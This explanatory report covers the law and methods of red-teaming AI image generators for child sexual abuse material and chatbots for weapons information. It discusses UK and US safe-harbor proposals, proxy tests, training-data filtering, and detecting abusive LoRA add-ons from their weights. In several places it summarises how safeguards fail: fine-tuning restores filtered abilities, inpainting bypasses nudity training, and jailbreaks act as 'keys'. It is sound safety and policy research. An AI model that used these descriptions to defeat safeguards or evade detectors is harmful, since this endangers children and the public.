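Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who proposed the present wording, gave the government's reasons in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). He wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. The bill already contained a power to authorize tests for CSAM. His amendments extended it to tests for extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images of adults, and advice on grooming.

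The Internet Watch Foundation, which had recorded a steep rise in AI-generated abuse videos, supported the change. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said it could be a vital step toward making AI products safe before release. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing could not be optional and called for a legal duty on developers to use the new provision.

Section 111 does not require companies to test. A voluntary scheme will mainly help companies that already want to test, and those with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to apply. A duty to test would cover them too, but ministers can hardly require testing before they have made it lawful. They would also need to make arrangements for small developers that could not meet the conditions, perhaps by letting an authorized body test on their behalf.

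### Why Arkansas cannot block a federal charge

Arkansas has a limited testing exemption, though Mai and colleagues list none in any American state. Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) made it a crime to possess computer-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. It exempts an "interactive computer service" for images generated in adversarial testing, if the testing is done in good faith and aims to prevent, detect or mitigate the risk that AI systems will generate such material. The governor signed the bill on April 22, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences* (2025).

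Under federal law, an "interactive computer service" is roughly a service that gives many users access to a server. A company that offers an image generator online should qualify, but an independent auditor or someone studying a downloaded model alone probably would not.

More importantly, the exemption applies only to Arkansas law, and a state cannot exempt anyone from federal criminal law. State-licensed cannabis shops, for example, have broken federal drug law for years. Similarly, a tester who follows the Arkansas rule could still face a federal charge of producing an obscene image. Federal prosecutors would have to show a link to interstate commerce, but using the internet is normally enough.

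An Arkansas exemption also does not change other states' laws. By August 2025, 45 states had laws covering AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to research cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). A company with staff or servers in several states could need an exemption from each state as well as from Congress.

### Four ways the federal government could protect testers

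Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, has argued for a federal safe harbor, a rule that would shield good-faith testers from liability if they met certain conditions. She described four possible routes in comments to Mithani (2025), published in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

**A statute** would give the strongest protection, and Pfefferkorn prefers this option. Congress could define who may test and under what conditions, and the rule would bind federal prosecutors until Congress changed it. She recommends a short, narrow bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote. But that Act mainly made companies keep evidence for longer, and letting companies generate CSAM would be harder to defend politically. The statute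 would also have to address the duty to report to NCMEC, because otherwise each successful test might require a report. It would not override state laws unless Congress included a provision to do so.

**A Justice Department policy** could come sooner, because it needs no vote in Congress. In 2022 the department announced that it would not prosecute "good-faith security research" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Before then, researchers who found a security flaw risked prosecution for reporting it.

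The 2022 policy shows that such a promise guarantees little. It protects only research done "solely" in good faith, so prosecutors can still pursue people whose motives they consider mixed, as LexBlog pointed out. ITPro's *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review* noted that the department gave no concrete guidance on which activities qualified. Such a policy also cannot bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it.

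The last of these limits is more serious for CSAM than for hacking. Section 3299 of Title 18 allows federal prosecutors to bring felony charges under section 2252A at any time, so a new administration could charge a company over tests it ran years earlier under an old policy. The company could argue that it relied on an official assurance. Courts sometimes accept this defense, but a careful lawyer would not want to depend on it.

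Hacking law is also an imperfect comparison because a company can consent to an attack on its own computers, which usually makes the attack lawful, while nobody can consent to the creation of CSAM. In addition, a security test need not leave anything illegal behind, whereas a successful CSAM test produces an image that is illegal to keep. A Justice Department policy for AI testers would therefore need rules on storing and destroying outputs, which the security policy did not need.

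**An executive order** could direct the Justice Department to adopt such a policy, but it could not amend a criminal statute. It also could not protect testers from state charges, because executive orders "cannot require or forbid states to do anything", as Pfefferkorn (2025) wrote about a different order in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*. A later president could revoke it, as President Trump did with President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office.

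A private agreement with the Justice Department could give one company legal assurance about one testing program. Pfefferkorn objects that this approach does not scale, because each company would have to negotiate its own terms. A small laboratory may lack the lawyers and contacts that large developers have. Other testers could not rely on the agreement and might never learn what it allowed.

Pfefferkorn renewed her call in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexualized images of real people. According to Newser, she wrote in the *New York Times* that Congress should hold immediate hearings and start work on a safe harbor.

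### OpenAI's proposal and the bills in Congress

In April 2026, OpenAI asked states to create a safe harbor for good-faith work on child safety, including red teaming, and asked federal policymakers to protect "good-faith image-based red teaming with the U.S. Department of Justice". OpenAI would benefit from both changes. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed the proposals as a whole, and NCMEC's chief executive was also encouraging, but none of them specifically endorsed letting companies generate illegal images.

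OpenAI says that the safe harbor should not protect "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Taken literally, excluding "unlawful" conduct would defeat the purpose, because testers need a safe harbor for conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. A workable statute would have to list the offenses it protects testers from, as section 112 does in the UK.

In the same document, OpenAI asks states to make clear that attempting to generate CSAM is a crime even if the model's safeguards block the image. This would help prosecutors charge offenders, but a tester checking a safeguard sends the same kind of request. A state that adopted this part of the proposal without the safe harbor would make testing legally riskier than it is now.

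Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5057, the bill before Congress closest to this subject, on July 21, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST 90 days from enactment to begin developing performance benchmarks for preventing synthetic CSAM and 180 days to set up a voluntary testing program for vendors. Federal agencies could not buy or use a model if a federal court had found that it generated child pornography or if it did not comply with NIST's guidance on such material.

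The bill would therefore give companies more reason to test, but it contains no exemption from the federal offenses, so NIST and the vendors would have to rely on tests that produce no illegal images. The bill would also ban offering the public a tool designed and promoted for circumventing a model's safeguards against child pornography, and it would let developers sue violators for statutory damages of $50,000. The ban has no exception for research, so red teams and other researchers who published software for testing those safeguards could face a claim.

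S. 3023 would give immunity to approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). AI testers could not use this immunity. The bill's security conditions resemble those that the REPORT Act sets for NCMEC's vendors. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, and the House received it the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The vote suggests that senators will accept a narrow immunity with strict security rules, at least for companies that help the police store existing material.

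Another bill, from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, concerns removing CSAM from training data. It would give legal protection to companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Protection for screening a dataset would not necessarily cover prompting a finished model.

### What EU law leaves to member states

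The European Union has no equivalent of section 111. Under its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, member states must criminalize producing, possessing and distributing CSAM "without right". According to the directive's recitals, this phrase allows but does not require member states to provide a defense for scientific purposes, among others.

The recitals to the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate CSAM rely on the same phrase, so a tester in Paris or Dublin needs a defense under French or Irish criminal law. The AI Office cannot authorize conduct that is a crime under national law.

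### Arguments over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that developers cannot be sure a model is safe without trying to make it fail. Removing pictures of children from the training data may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model trained after about 94 percent of the images of one concept, such as children, had been removed from its data. The model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. Like other proxy tests, this one cannot show that the model would produce CSAM, but it gives developers good reason to check.

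The current rules also slow down work on child safety. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, has to send its models to partners who can legally handle CSAM and wait for their feedback. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, said that Thorn would do more red teaming itself if the legal risks were clearer.

One objection is that **offenders could pose as testers**. Someone caught with abuse images could claim to have been checking a model's safeguards, and a broad good-faith defense would leave a jury to decide whether to believe it. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. The UK scheme goes further by requiring a minister's authorization in advance, so a court can check whether the defendant had one. Neither rule stops an offender from getting a job as a tester, which is a reason to require logs and supervision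 too.

Pfefferkorn has also met the objection in Washington that a safe harbor would **help large technology companies** that deserve punishment. She replies that tens of millions of people use these companies' models, so the public benefits if the companies make them safer. Congress could also limit the immunity to generating images in controlled evaluations, so that a company would still be liable if it released a model that it knew to be unsafe.

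The harm to the people depicted is a harder objection to answer. Mai and colleagues, who favor more research, write that generating a new image "is itself a revictimization". If a model has learned from photographs of real abuse, its outputs may resemble a survivor who never agreed to be part of a test. Supporters can reply that a short test may prevent offenders from making far more images, and that testers can stop at the first failure, limit who sees the result and delete it promptly. These measures reduce the harm but don't remove it, so the case for an exemption depends on whether direct tests reveal faults that lawful ones miss.

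Strict conditions would also **exclude small and academic testers**. Outside AI researchers already lack the legal protections that security researchers have, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for a safe harbor for independent evaluation. Pfefferkorn's limit would exclude academics without a company contract. In the UK, ministers could authorize a university, but fees and security requirements might cost too much for a single research project.

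The exclusion matters most for open-weight models. Mithani reports that offenders use these models to make many of the AI-generated abuse images in circulation. Researchers who study a modified version may have no company to employ or contract them, so a safe harbor limited to company staff and contractors would not cover them.

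## Testing child safety without producing illegal images

Developers who cannot lawfully ask an image generator for CSAM have to find out indirectly what it would produce. Kale and colleagues write that developers report either testing proxy concepts or not testing at all. Those who test can send forbidden requests to a text filter, try the lawful parts of a picture separately, experiment with harmless stand-ins, examine a model's internal numbers, or ask a hotline or the police for help. Each method measures something narrower than a direct test would.

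### Checking whether a system refuses written requests

An online image service often checks requests before generating an image. It may use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "allowed" and "blocked". A tester can disconnect this classifier from the generator, send it thousands of written requests for prohibited pictures and count how many it lets through. A tester can send requests directly to a text-only chatbot and grade its replies, subject to the limits on obscene text.

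A developer can easily repeat these tests for every new version and quickly see whether an update has weakened a safeguard. The tester can also mix in innocent requests, such as a picture of a child's birthday party, to check that the classifier does not block everything that mentions children.

Test results depend on who writes the prompts. Kale and colleagues warn that red teamers' prompts may not resemble what offenders type, and that offenders quickly find new ways around safeguards. Most organizations have no offender data, and no public benchmark exists for comparing their classifiers. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Tech Coalition, an industry group against online child sexual exploitation, recommends testing in several languages, over several turns of a conversation and with tactics that change as offenders' do. Companies can also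 get real examples of offenders' prompts by joining programs that share data about abuse between platforms.

A request that gets through the filter reveals a gap, but the tester does not know what image the generator would have produced. The image might have been innocent, or a second classifier might have caught it. Testing that second classifier on real examples requires illegal images, so the developer needs a partner that is legally allowed to hold them. Filter tests reveal little about the safety of an open-weight model, because users can remove the filter.

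### Testing the lawful parts separately

Image generators can combine things they have never seen together. A model trained on pictures of cats and pictures of spacesuits may be able to draw a cat in a spacesuit. Because of this ability, called **compositionality**, removing CSAM from the training data does not guarantee a safe model. The model may still combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography.

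Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, uses compositionality as a rule of thumb. Mithani reports that Thorn suggests a model able to create images of children and images of nude adults can also create sexual images of children. Testers can therefore request each kind of image separately and treat a model that produces both as capable of producing CSAM. They need to be careful when requesting a nude adult, since the model could return an image of someone who looks younger.

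This rule is cautious but crude, because it would classify most general image generators trained on unfiltered web data as dangerous without distinguishing those that would produce CSAM on the first request from those that would do so only after thousands. It is hard to infer that difference from the separate scores. Mai and colleagues describe theoretical work in which the ability to combine concepts depends on the product of the individual abilities, so a model that is weak at either one will seldom combine them. They also cite benchmarks in which image quality fell as prompts included more concepts, and in which results changed with the wording of the prompt.

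The capabilities needed to produce CSAM may also be spread across several tools. An offender can combine a general photo-editing program with a small file that teaches it one person's face. Neither is a CSAM generator on its own, so a tester who examined them separately could pass both. Editing can also restore abilities that a developer thought it had removed. Mai and colleagues cite evidence that inpainting, which replaces a selected area of a picture, can make a model produce nudity after its developer trained it not to.

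Testers can directly check whether some commercial products will make nude images of adults. In an audit that Mai and colleagues describe, researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces onto nude images, and 70 percent did so. A service that accepts such requests for adults may also lack safeguards for children, but it might run a separate age check, which this kind of audit would not test. Such audits can also produce illegal images if the person shown has not consented or turns out to be under 18.

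### Hair color and eyeglasses

Researchers can measure how often a model combines two concepts by using harmless concepts in place of both. Kale and colleagues used hair color and eyeglasses. They took photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels. They trained each model on 4,000 pictures of people with one hair color and without glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses and without that hair color. Each model had 295 million parameters, which is small for an image generator. The researchers then counted how many of the generated images showed both that hair color and glasses.

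The rate rose suddenly for blond hair. When the training data included 750 pictures of eyeglasses, about 0.1 percent of the outputs showed a blond person in glasses. With 1,000 pictures, a third more, the share was 1.5 percent, about fifteen times as high.

The way a user operates the model also affects the results. These generators turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. In the blond-hair test, the researchers gave the model either no instruction or an average of the two concepts, kept that setting for every step and reported whichever method gave the higher rate. In a second test, with black hair, they steered the early steps toward one concept and the later steps toward the other. More than 25 percent of the outputs then showed both concepts, although the training data included only 250 pictures of eyeglasses. With 64 pictures, the rate was still about 9 percent.

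Kale and colleagues call the first measurement "propensity", which is how often a model makes the combination under a fixed setting. They call the second "capability", which is what someone can get by steering the model. They changed the hair color as well as the sampling method, so the sampling method may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a tester who only types ordinary prompts could greatly underestimate a model's capability. Capability is the better measure for an open-weight model, because its users control every step. For an online service that accepts only a written prompt, propensity may be closer to what an offender would encounter.

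The threshold of 750 to 1,000 images applies to one small model and one pair of concepts. Nobody yet knows how it changes with larger models, so a developer cannot treat it as a safe number to leave in a dataset.

### Removing children from the training data

Compositionality suggests removing one of the two concepts as a safeguard. Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how much protection this gives. The results that Elissa Redmiles, a member of the team, described to Mithani were early findings from this study.

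The researchers first had to find the pictures of children in their two datasets. They compared more than 20 automatic methods, which looked for young faces, asked another AI model about the picture or searched its caption for words such as "toddler". On CC3M, a set of about 2.3 million captioned web images, the best method found 93.9 percent of the pictures of children but also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the other pictures. On LAION-Face, a set of 34.3 million images with human faces, the most accurate method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, so the researchers chose a faster one that found 87.3 percent. The commonly quoted figure of 94 percent therefore applies only to CC3M. By their estimates, about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

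For each dataset, Creţu and colleagues then trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering, using the design of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight generator. They used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognizable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. Paid raters judged whether each picture showed a child in glasses and how old the child looked.

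The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The table shows the number of attempts needed for the filtered models and the average age that raters gave the children.

| Model and method | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
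|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, ordinary prompts | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts improved by a program | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then retrained on 1,000 pictures of children | One more than baseline | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering made the models harder to misuse, but an offender could try a dozen times in a few minutes. The clearest effect was that the children in the filtered models' pictures looked about seven years older. This might put off some offenders, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

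Anyone who can modify the model can undo most of this effect. The retraining in the last row took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers also taught the models to draw particular children, using eight photographs of each of three child actors. This took 36 minutes, and the filtered models then did about as well as the unfiltered ones. That comparison is less certain because only five people rated the pictures, all from the research group so that strangers would not see them.

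Even a perfect filter on training data would not solve the problem for open-weight models. To imitate such a filter, Creţu and colleagues chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released after an existing version of Stable Diffusion had been trained. No prompt they tried made the model draw it. After they retrained the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 outputs showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

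Kale and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about partial filtering. They read the sharp threshold in their experiment as a sign that it may work, although they say it would have to meet a high standard. The two sets of results are compatible, because the filters left far more pictures of children than the number of eyeglasses pictures at which the blond-hair model improved: about ten times as many in CC3M and about 500 times as many in LAION-Face. This comparison is rough because the models and data differ.

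Even a filter that keeps the success rate below such a threshold might not stop a patient offender. By the 95 percent measure, a success rate of 1.5 percent means about 200 attempts, and 0.1 percent means about 3,000. Someone running an open-weight model at home could make 3,000 pictures overnight and have software sort them. On an online service, 3,000 suspicious requests would give the provider many chances to notice the user and close the account, although offenders can spread their requests over several accounts. Filtering is therefore most useful to a company that keeps its model private and monitors how people use it.

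The safeguard also has drawbacks. After filtering, the LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and both filtered models made women look older when asked for a "mother". Another team removed all people from a model's training data and then could not get it to draw people. Such a model is safer, but few customers would want it.

Researchers who test with harmless concepts can use an offender's methods in full. For example, the program that improved the prompts examined each batch of pictures before rewriting the request. A company could not lawfully run the same search for CSAM in the United States, because every successful round would create CSAM. However, results from harmless concepts may not apply to CSAM, which Creţu and colleagues acknowledge is more complex than a picture of a child in glasses.

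### Inspecting an add-on without making a picture

Unlike a developer, a website that hosts models needs to know whether the files its users upload were made to produce CSAM. Most such files are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), add-ons that change a general model's behavior by adjusting a small share of its parameters. A LoRA takes up only a few megabytes, so offenders can exchange it easily.

An uploader's description of an image add-on is not reliable evidence of its purpose. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected data on 63,288 add-ons from a large hosting platform. Only 21 percent came with a detailed record of how their makers had trained them, and a maker can falsify such a record. Running an add-on to see what it produces could be a crime. Researchers have therefore tried to infer an add-on's purpose from its weights.

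In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) examine the model's activations, the temporary values it computes while it works. They install the add-on, feed the model random noise without a prompt, record the activations at each step and average them. They never turn the result into a picture. A simple classifier trained on add-ons of known types then predicts which type the new one most resembles. Because the method uses the same kind of noise the model normally starts from, testers do not have to guess what an offender would type.

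The researchers first used adult pornography as a stand-in. They trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on pornography, varying the training settings so that the classifier could not use them as clues. They then tested the classifier on add-ons that users had uploaded to CivitAI, a site for sharing image models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random add-on of the target type than to a random one of another type. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

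On CivitAI's files, the activation method scored 0.924, about the same as the 0.920 scored by a classifier that read the add-ons' raw parameters. The pornographic add-ons tended to change the model by larger amounts, so the raw-parameter classifier could partly rely on the size of the change, and an offender could defeat it by rescaling the file. When the researchers rescaled every add-on to the same size, the raw-parameter classifier's score fell to 0.832, while the activation method's score rose slightly to 0.943.

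The last test used real CSAM add-ons, which stayed with organizations authorized to hold them. The method identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for a larger version called SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev, a newer model. For the two Stable Diffusion models, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the add-ons for ordinary pictures. For FLUX.1-dev, it flagged 4.21 percent of the add-ons for ordinary pictures and 1.90 percent of those for adult pornography. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of the flagged pornographic add-ons may have been trained on CSAM and therefore flagged correctly.

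This is the best evidence so far that image-free detection works on the illegal category itself, but the samples are small. A method that missed 15 percent of CSAM add-ons would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching 18 out of 18, and one that missed about 4 percent would have the same chance of catching 74 out of 74. For security reasons, the researchers also withheld where the add-ons came from and how they were verified, so outsiders cannot check whether they are typical.

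False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. CivitAI has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of add-ons in one month. A site that screened 200,000 harmless files with a 1 percent error rate would flag 2,000 of them, and its staff could not lawfully check them by generating pictures. The site would have to remove the files on suspicion, look for other evidence or send them to someone with legal authority.

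The activation method may also carry some legal risk. It runs the model through its usual steps, and the final numbers may be data that a decoder could turn into a picture. American law treats such data like the picture itself. It is unclear whether a court would apply that rule to numbers that exist briefly in a computer's memory, but a cautious tester could stop before the last steps. Also out of caution, Suriyakumar and colleagues did not search for the most informative noise patterns. They feared that the search might find patterns that produce CSAM, and that a court might treat the search as evidence of intent.

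Africa and colleagues avoid this risk by never running the model. An add-on changes each affected layer's table of parameters, W, by an amount ΔW = BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. From each ΔW, they calculate the direction in which the add-on pushes the layer's output most strongly (mathematically, its leading left singular vector). They join these directions into one list of numbers and give it to a simple classifier. The list records direction but not size, so rescaling the file does not affect the classifier's result.

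The researchers, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, used no illegal material and tested for apparent age as a stand-in. They trained 300 of the 957 harmless add-ons in their main test on computer-generated faces of children, youths or adults, and the rest on subjects such as birds, textures and landscapes. The classifier separated the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993. The activation method scored 0.967 on the same task but did slightly better than the classifier on the full range of subjects, and combining the two methods worked best.

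A classifier trained only on the age groups made no confident errors on 627 add-ons for unrelated subjects. It also did fairly well on 60 add-ons that affected age only when the prompt contained a secret trigger word. It scored 0.96 at recognizing those whose hidden age group was children and averaged 0.83 across the three age groups.

Add-ons that the researchers trained on pictures of both adults and children were harder to detect. The classifier's estimate that the subject was a child passed the midpoint only when about 55 percent of the pictures showed children. An offender's add-on trained mainly on adult pornography, with fewer pictures of children, might therefore escape notice unless the site set a lower threshold. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade detection and withheld the details.

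The larger limitation is that Africa and colleagues' method recognizes children but not abuse, so it would give the same warning for an add-on that draws children for storybooks. A site could add a second classifier for sexual content, but nobody has shown that the two together would recognize an add-on trained on CSAM. For now, the method could help a site decide which files to examine first.

Developers cannot use either method to determine whether a new general-purpose image generator is safe to release. Both methods look for specialized add-ons, but a general model may be able to produce CSAM without any specialization. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave that question open and do not cover abilities that appear only when a user combines several add-ons.

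Other researchers have proposed an alternative, prompt-agnostic image-free auditing, but it requires a few pictures of what the tester is looking for. This is not a problem when the target is a cartoon character, but it means that only a hotline or the police could use the method to test for CSAM.

### Sending the test to a partner

A developer can send its software to an organization that may lawfully hold CSAM. The organization runs the software on its own collection and returns the results, such as the share of abusive images that a classifier detected, but never the images themselves. For classifiers, this gives better evidence than testing on any substitute, because the test uses the kind of material the classifier will process in use.

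Testing through an outside partner is also slow. Engineers normally improve a classifier by looking at its mistakes, changing the program and testing it again, perhaps several times a day, but Thorn's engineers cannot look at the mistakes. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that working through a partner was "probably one of the most unique challenges to this work". He said it limits how fast Thorn can move and makes Thorn rely heavily on strong relationships with its partners. A new company would have to build those relationships before it could run its first test.

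Security rules can also weaken the test. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 512 samples of noise for each Stable Diffusion add-on but only 4 for each FLUX.1-dev add-on. They attribute the difference to limits on computing and to the security arrangements around the illegal files. FLUX.1-dev also had the highest rate of false alarms. The small number of samples may have contributed, but they did not test this.

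The partner's legal powers also limit what it can test. A hotline can test a classifier on images it already holds, but Kale and colleagues say it cannot assess whether a generative model produces CSAM. Police can, but investigators who test a company's product have less time to find victims and offenders. A developer may therefore find a partner to test a new image generator's output filter but none to test the generator itself.

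Kale and colleagues want governments to set up secure ways for vetted institutions to evaluate models for this ability. The British technology testing defence could provide one. Until then, it makes sense to develop a method on harmless stand-ins, where engineers can work quickly, and use the partner's time for a final check on real material. Working in this order let Suriyakumar and colleagues discover the problem with rescaled files before they involved anyone who held CSAM.

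### What industry now recommends

Companies have said little publicly about how they test. In 2024, CivitAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that committed to Thorn's "Safety by Design" principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not describe its methods.

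In its July 2026 guide, the Tech Coalition advises companies to test content, behavior and scenarios that they can examine lawfully instead of trying to produce illegal material. It wants child-safety specialists and lawyers involved from the start to decide which risks a team may test directly and which need a proxy. For instance, a team might ask a chatbot directly for advice on grooming but use a proxy for an image test. The guide does not name proxies or set a pass mark, so two companies could follow it and run very different tests.

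Because a lawful prompt can still accidentally produce CSAM, the guide also tells companies to decide in advance how staff will respond and whom they will tell.

The Tech Coalition has written a standard template that companies required to report to NCMEC can use for AI-generated CSAM, including material from red teaming. A company can use it to tell NCMEC and the police that an image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so they can prioritize reports in which a child may be in danger. Completing the template does not protect the company from prosecution, and it would be a poor defense for a team that had planned to generate the image.

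Much of the guide concerns how outsiders should read the results. It points out that 500 harmful outputs are a failure rate of 50 percent in 1,000 attempts but only 0.005 percent in 10 million. A higher count can also mean that a company has improved its testing or started looking for a new kind of attack. Manual red teaming is good at finding unfamiliar weaknesses but does not produce representative rates, while automated testing covers more prompts but may miss new tactics.

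The Tech Coalition's argument is sound, although the group represents technology companies, which have an interest in discouraging headlines about failure counts. If regulators or journalists ranked companies by their number of reported failures, the company that tested least would look safest. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the company also discloses how many attempts it made, what it used as a stand-in and which tests it left out for legal reasons.

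## Weapons information: when writing or passing on a test question is a crime

No general US law bans possessing information about biological or chemical weapons, so an American tester can usually ask a chatbot for dangerous advice and keep the answer, which nobody testing an image generator for CSAM can safely do. Most American offenses depend on intent or knowledge, while British law can also punish possession without a reasonable excuse. Nuclear weapons information is the main American exception, because it can be secret no matter who produces it.

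### What a US prosecutor would have to prove

Section 175 of the federal criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". Knowingly assisting a foreign state or any organization to do so is also a crime. The maximum sentence is life in prison. A document about a pathogen is not a biological agent, so the assistance offense is the one that could apply to a tester who handles only text. The prosecutor would have to prove that the tester knew the text was helping a state or group to obtain a weapon. The section also excludes "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes from its definition of weapon use.

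The corresponding law on chemical weapons, section 229, covers assistance to any person, including someone acting alone. It too leaves room for peaceful research.

Section 842(p) is closer to what testers do. It concerns teaching someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), this is a crime if the defendant either intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. Either offense carries up to 20 years in prison, and companies as well as individuals can commit it. Both offenses remain in the current code, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842*.

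Suppose a tester emails a grader a reference answer about producing a nerve agent. A prosecutor would easily prove that the tester distributed information about a weapon of mass destruction. The case would still fail, because the tester wanted the grader to score a model and knew of no plan to attack anyone. Section 842(p) doesn't cover writing or storing the answer, since the tester hasn't yet passed it on.

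Publishing a test set is also unlikely to be an offense under this section. The first offense requires a team to intend the crime, and the second requires it to know what a particular recipient intends. A team that posts its questions and answers online knows only that a stranger could misuse them.

Congress included these mental requirements because of the First Amendment. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, and senators began pressing for a ban that year. An early Senate version covered information that the speaker knew would be used for any federal crime. Commentators questioned whether it was constitutional, and explosives manufacturers, who train people for legitimate work, had reservations. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless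 action and is likely to succeed. The Congressional Research Service notes that later decisions seem to give the government more room to punish people who instruct particular individuals in a specific offense. The final law focuses on that kind of instruction.

A tester could still commit the second offense by ignoring a warning. Some studies give volunteers access to a model to measure how much it helps them plan an attack. If a volunteer told the staff he meant to carry out the plan, and they kept giving him the model's answers, they would have the knowledge the offense requires. Courts can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it. Separate laws against supporting terrorist groups can cover training and expert advice, so testers have another reason to check who their volunteers and contractors are.

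### Possession under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offense to collect or record information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. It also bans possessing a document that contains such information and, since 2019, viewing one online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

In a 2009 ruling, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, said the prosecution must prove that the defendant had control of a record likely to provide practical assistance to a terrorist, knew they had it, and knew what kind of information it contained, according to a passage reproduced by lagen.nu. The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. The information must be useful specifically to terrorists, so instructions for building a bomb would qualify, but a general chemistry textbook normally would not.

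For a test set, the reference answers and successful model outputs carry the most risk. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, concluded in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) that section 58 covers attack advice from a chatbot, just as it covers advice from a website. He doubted that every conversation with an online model would count as viewing a document, but a tester who saves the conversation has a record of it.

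Most prompts contain nothing useful to a terrorist. A jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, may be an exception. Hall notes that section 58 can cover an electronic key that gives access to useful information. A prosecutor could argue that a jailbreak which unlocks bomb-making instructions is also a key, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

Hall also argues that a model can itself be the prohibited record if someone has specially adapted it to give information for planning attacks. An ordinary chatbot would not count merely because people can misuse it. But testers sometimes retrain an open-weight model to find out the worst an offender could make it do. If Hall is right, a British team that trained a model to answer questions about attacks could need a reasonable excuse for keeping the model as well as its answers.

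Publication can also fall under section 2 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006. A publisher can commit this offense by being reckless about helping terrorists, whereas section 842(p) in the United States requires intent or knowledge. The British offense also requires that some readers would understand the material to be included wholly or mainly to help them commit or prepare attacks. A test set clearly labeled as such should not meet that requirement, but detailed answers copied without the label might.

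### How courts interpret a reasonable excuse

Section 58 lists academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. It also excuses people who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained prohibited information. This last excuse could help a team that downloads a large collection of web pages without knowing what is in it, but not one that searches the collection for dangerous passages.

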